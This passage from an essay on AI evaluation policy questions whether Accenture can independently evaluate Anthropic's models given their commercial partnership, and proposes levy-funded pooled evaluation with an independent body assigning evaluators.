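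Accenture's position is more troubling. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership that included a dedicated business group inside Accenture and training in Claude for about 30,000 of its staff. This appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but that may not keep it independent, since Andersen was also large enough to survive without Enron's.

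*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on frontier developers could finance such a pool, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and send a second team to repeat some of their work. Evaluators could not be assigned entirely at random, the way auditors were in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills and an expert on biological weapons cannot replace an expert on deceptive models. But the body could choose among those qualified for each job, and a company that disliked a report could not choose a different evaluator the following year.
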